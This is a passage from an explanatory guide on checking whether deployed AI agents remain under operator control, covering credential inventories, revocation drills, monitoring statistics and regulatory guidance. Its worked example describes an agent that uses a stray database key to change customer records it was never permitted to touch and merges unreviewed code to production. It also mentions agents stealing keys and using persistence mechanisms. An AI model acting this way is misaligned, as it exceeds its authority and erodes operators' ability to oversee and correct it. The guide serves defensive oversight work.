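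| Can the operator attribute recent actions? | Logs the agent can't edit identify the agent and the person who set the task | A log that shows only a shared key |
| Does something outside the agent enforce its limits? | A forbidden test request fails | An instruction file |
| Does revocation work when somebody tries it? | The old credential fails in a drill | A written procedure that nobody has used |
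| Has the agent made anything that outlasts revocation? | Somebody has explained every new account, key, scheduled job and code change since a known date | The agent has gone quiet |

Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. A log entry that supports this would need more than a name. It would record who set the task, which agents passed it on, what the agent did and to which system, and what material led to the action. Investigators could then distinguish an agent that misread its user's instructions from one that followed instructions in a stranger's email.

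The operator can test the limit on the billing key, for example, by trying to change a dummy invoice. The operator should run the test from the agent's own machine, because some services apply different rules to different machines. A key still needs such a limit after it is moved into a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials securely. As Borah notes, the move changes how a company stores the key but not what the key permits.

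In a revocation drill, the operator revokes a credential, tries to use it again and times how long it takes to fail. Some services accept an access token without checking with the issuer each time, so a token issued just before the revocation may keep working until it expires.

Borah suggests judging a company by its time to revocation, which is the time between when a credential is compromised and when it stops working. This is more informative than the share of agents in the company's inventory, because a company can list every agent and still take weeks to cut one off. A revocation drill measures only the last part of that time, and only for credentials the company knows about. If a company can revoke any listed key in ten seconds but takes three days to notice a theft, its time to revocation is about three days. Borah therefore also recommends credentials that expire sooner than the company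 would normally detect a problem.

Anything that outlasts the revocation of an agent's access could let a problem continue after the operator believes it is over. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, advises organisations to map and restrict an agent's possible "persistence mechanisms", the ways it could keep its access or keep running. For an ordinary operator, these include new accounts and keys, mail-forwarding rules, scheduled jobs, helper agents and merged code. Merged code needs particular care because it runs with the company's own authority, even if the agent that wrote it has lost its credentials. A list of accounts can also miss something important, such as the signing key that OpenAI's agents stole.

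### Why a quiet log is weak evidence

Suppose a company runs 1,000 similar agents and 50 of them have a problem, so an agent picked at random has a 5% chance of having one. The company's monitoring catches 60% of problems and never raises a false alarm, so it flags 30 agents and gives the other 970 a clean report. Twenty of those 970 have a problem that the monitoring missed, so the chance that an agent with a clean report has a problem is 20/970, or about 2.1%.

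If p is the chance of a problem before the report and d is the share of problems the monitoring would catch, the chance of a problem after a clean report is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

| Problems the monitoring would catch | Agents with a clean report | Problems among them | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 970 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 30% | 985 | 35 | 3.6% |
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

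A monitor that can't detect anything also produces a clean report, which leaves the chance at 5%. An operator who doesn't know what the monitor would catch can't tell which row applies.

Waiting for more clean reports may not help much. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents have a problem, monitoring cannot detect 25 of them, and each weekly report has a 60% chance of catching any of the others. After one clean report, the chance that an agent has a problem falls from 5% to 3.6%. More clean reports can't lower it below about 2.6%, because the 25 undetectable agents remain among the 975 that never trigger an alarm. An agent that reads files with a colleague's key could be one of the 25, since its activity looks like the colleague's.

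The operator can estimate how often the monitoring catches violations by staging harmless ones. If it catches six out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%, so the chance of a problem after a clean report could be from about 0.6% to 3.7%. The test also covers only the kinds of problem the tester thought of.

Real monitoring also raises false alarms. If the monitoring with the 60% catch rate also flagged 10% of healthy agents, then among 1,000 agents it would produce 95 false alarms alongside the 30 real ones. Only 24% of alarms would indicate a problem, and a company that stopped an agent at every alarm would stop about three healthy agents for each faulty one. These figures assume that 5% of agents are faulty, so an operator should check whether a decision still makes sense at 1% or 20%.

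### A record changed outside the task

On Monday morning, the invented company's finance manager notices that a customer's payment terms changed over the weekend from 30 days to 90. The agent had been answering billing questions from the mailbox. Those terms are stored in the production database, which the company never gave the agent permission to use.

The operator saves copies of the logs and the build machine's disk, pauses the agent for the morning, and works through the five questions.

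The inventory matches the lists from the issuing systems, and a new search of the build machine finds no other working keys. The inventory also includes the key in the file, which shows how the agent could have reached the database. It lists no owner for that key, which may explain why nobody had moved it.

The database log shows that the change was made with this key, but a nightly reporting program also uses it. The build machine's log, which the company copies to a separate server, shows that the agent opened the key file at 02:09. The change was made at 02:10, while the agent was answering the customer's emailed request for longer terms. The operator can therefore be reasonably confident that the agent made the change.

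The limits failed. The agent's instruction file told it to leave production systems alone, but the database accepted the change anyway.

The operator confirms that revocation works by replacing the database key, giving the new one only to the reporting program, and checking that the old one fails. The other four credentials also passed a drill the previous month.

Finally, the operator looks for anything the agent left behind. The operator finds no new accounts, keys or forwarding rules in the services, and no new scheduled jobs on the build machine. But the agent merged three code changes over the weekend, and the repository's automation sent them to the production servers before anyone had read them.

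If a developer reads the three changes by noon and finds them harmless, the operator can restrict the agent and let it resume. The agent keeps the billing key and read access to the mailbox, and a person sends the replies it drafts. It loses the shell and the repository token until deployments require a colleague's approval and it can't reach the new database key. The operator also sends password resets for payroll and the domain registrar to another mailbox.

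Letting the agent keep its old access would be a mistake, since nothing would prevent it from making a similar change if another customer asked. Stopping it entirely would be hard to justify once the operator has closed the known routes and found nothing left behind.

One unknown answer is enough to change this decision:

| What the operator finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| Somebody had authorised the change, and all five answers are good | Continue |
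| The limits failed, but the other four answers are good | Restrict |
| Nobody can list the credentials on the build machine | Stop, replace every known credential and rebuild the machine |
| Nobody can tell whether the agent, the reporting program or a thief used the key | Stop, and replace the key for every program that uses it |
| Nobody knows whether revocation works | Stop, disconnect the machine and ask the services to block the accounts |
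| Nobody has read the merged code | Stop, and return the servers to the last reviewed version |

Restricting an agent's credentials doesn't help if nobody has read the code it wrote, because that code is already running on the production servers. Restricting an agent means revoking some of its access, so an operator who can't tell whether revocation works can't rely on restriction.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the operator's rules or controls. If the agent extended the payment terms on its own initiative, the change could be a control incident. If the customer had written the email to manipulate the agent, the same change would be an attack. The agencies also define a near-miss, which creates a foreseeable risk of a control incident but doesn't become one.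 If the agent had opened the key file and done nothing more, that might be a near-miss. The first steps on Monday morning are the same in each case, so the operator can settle the classification later, but the cause will affect which repair works.

### The cost of stopping and the cost of waiting

An agent is out of control if it acts outside its limits and the operator can't stop it. If the operator lacks the evidence to tell whether this is the case, control is unverified. That is true of the hypothetical agent as long as nobody has read the merged code. It is probably also true of many companies' agents, since managers in surveys were often more confident than their checks justified.

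Missing evidence about whether an agent is under control is a good reason to limit the agent temporarily and set a deadline for checking it. If operators treated missing evidence as proof of danger, they would switch off many useful agents, and staff might stop reporting gaps in the evidence. But an operator who waits for proof that an agent is out of control may get it only after the damage is done. An operator with evidence that an agent is evading its limits should stop the agent immediately.

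An operator can compare the cost of stopping the agent with the expected cost of letting it run. Suppose stopping it for a day costs the company $1,500 in delayed work. Let p be the chance that a problem is still active, h the chance that an active problem does its full damage within a day, and L the value of everything the agent can reach. The expected cost of letting it run for another day is p × h × L, so stopping it is cheaper if this exceeds $1,500.

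The eight reachable systems are together worth $2 million, so stopping is cheaper whenever p × h is above 0.075%. If p is 5%, h only has to exceed 1.5%. After the agent has broken a limit, p is likely to be higher. If it is 30%, h only has to exceed 0.25%.

If the agent can reach only the four issued systems, worth $20,000, stopping it is justified only when p × h exceeds 7.5%. A 5% chance of a problem would not be enough, even if the damage were certain to happen that day, because p × h would be 5% and the expected loss $1,000. Closing the extra routes first therefore gives the operator time to investigate without stopping all the agent's work.

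Not knowing the answer affects this calculation mainly through L, the possible loss. Until somebody reads the merged code, the operator can't assume that L is only $20,000 and has to use $2 million or more.

The averages don't suit every case. A company that could not survive a $2 million loss should stop its agent at a lower risk than the formula suggests. Stopping can also be dangerous if people depend on the agent, for example to pass on urgent medical messages. The operator then needs a person or a simpler program ready to take over, because otherwise the operator may hesitate to stop an agent that is doing harm.

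These decisions are easier to make before an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to write down how they will respond to defined scenarios, automate enforcement of that plan and run drills. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Automatic restriction is easier to justify than automatic shutdown because a false alarm would usually interrupt only part of the agent's work.

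### What official bodies ask of operators

Most official guidance on agents is voluntary. Singapore held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in May 2026, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the consensus that followed in July. The consensus includes ten principles for managing agents, among them least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. It advises operators to manage an agent's credentials throughout their lifecycle, protect logs from tampering and decide in advance when to intervene.

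The contributors define interruptibility as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using controls that the agent can't tamper with. They hold whoever runs the agent's environment responsible for both halting the agent and undoing its effects. They leave the safe retirement of agents to future work, including how to revoke credentials and end background tasks, so operators get less guidance on dealing with what an agent leaves behind.

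National cyber agencies give more direct instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, in guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also say that agents should not change their own privileges, and that people should decide which actions need approval. The invented company's agent would not meet this advice, because it could reach payroll and customer records.

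The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The agencies recommend building security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also advise limiting network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, and verifying containment after an incident before an agent resumes work.

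NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims to help agents act securely for users and work together across systems. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The identity work has so far produced more proposals and consultation than finished requirements. NIST's February concept paper on agent identity drew over 600 formal responses. In November, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) still described the project to demonstrate the paper's ideas as planned. The second post in NIST's series on the subject, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared in October.

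The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think its use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can override or stop it.

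The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so operators need to check which date now applies. An agent that answers billing questions and repairs code would probably not count as high-risk, but other laws, such as those on personal data, would still apply to its operator.

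### If complete verification is impossible

None of these checks can prove that an agent is under control. A search can miss a key, a drill covers only known credentials, and no general procedure can settle every question about who could gain access to what. The Australian Signals Directorate writes that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Incomplete checks can also do harm if they make an operator overconfident.

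An operator rarely needs proof that an agent is under control to make a sensible decision. The invented company could move the database key as soon as it found it in a readable file, without knowing whether other routes existed. Each route it closes reduces the possible loss, and each successful drill makes it more likely that the company can respond in time. Recording "unknown" for an incomplete check helps prevent overconfidence, because "unknown" leads to a different decision from "yes".

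Operators can also replace some of the things they can't verify. Searching the build machine for everything an agent might have left could take days and still miss something, while erasing the machine and rebuilding it from a clean copy may take only hours. Replacing the credentials it held makes stolen copies useless, even ones the operator doesn't know about, and returning the servers to reviewed code removes the agent's changes. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. The operator discards each machine after one task, so there is much less to search.

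Replacing an agent doesn't retrieve a customer list it has already sent out, or close an account it opened elsewhere under an invented name. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A company that could not accept the publication of its customer list should therefore keep the list where the agent has no known route to it, even if its logs have shown nothing unusual for a year.
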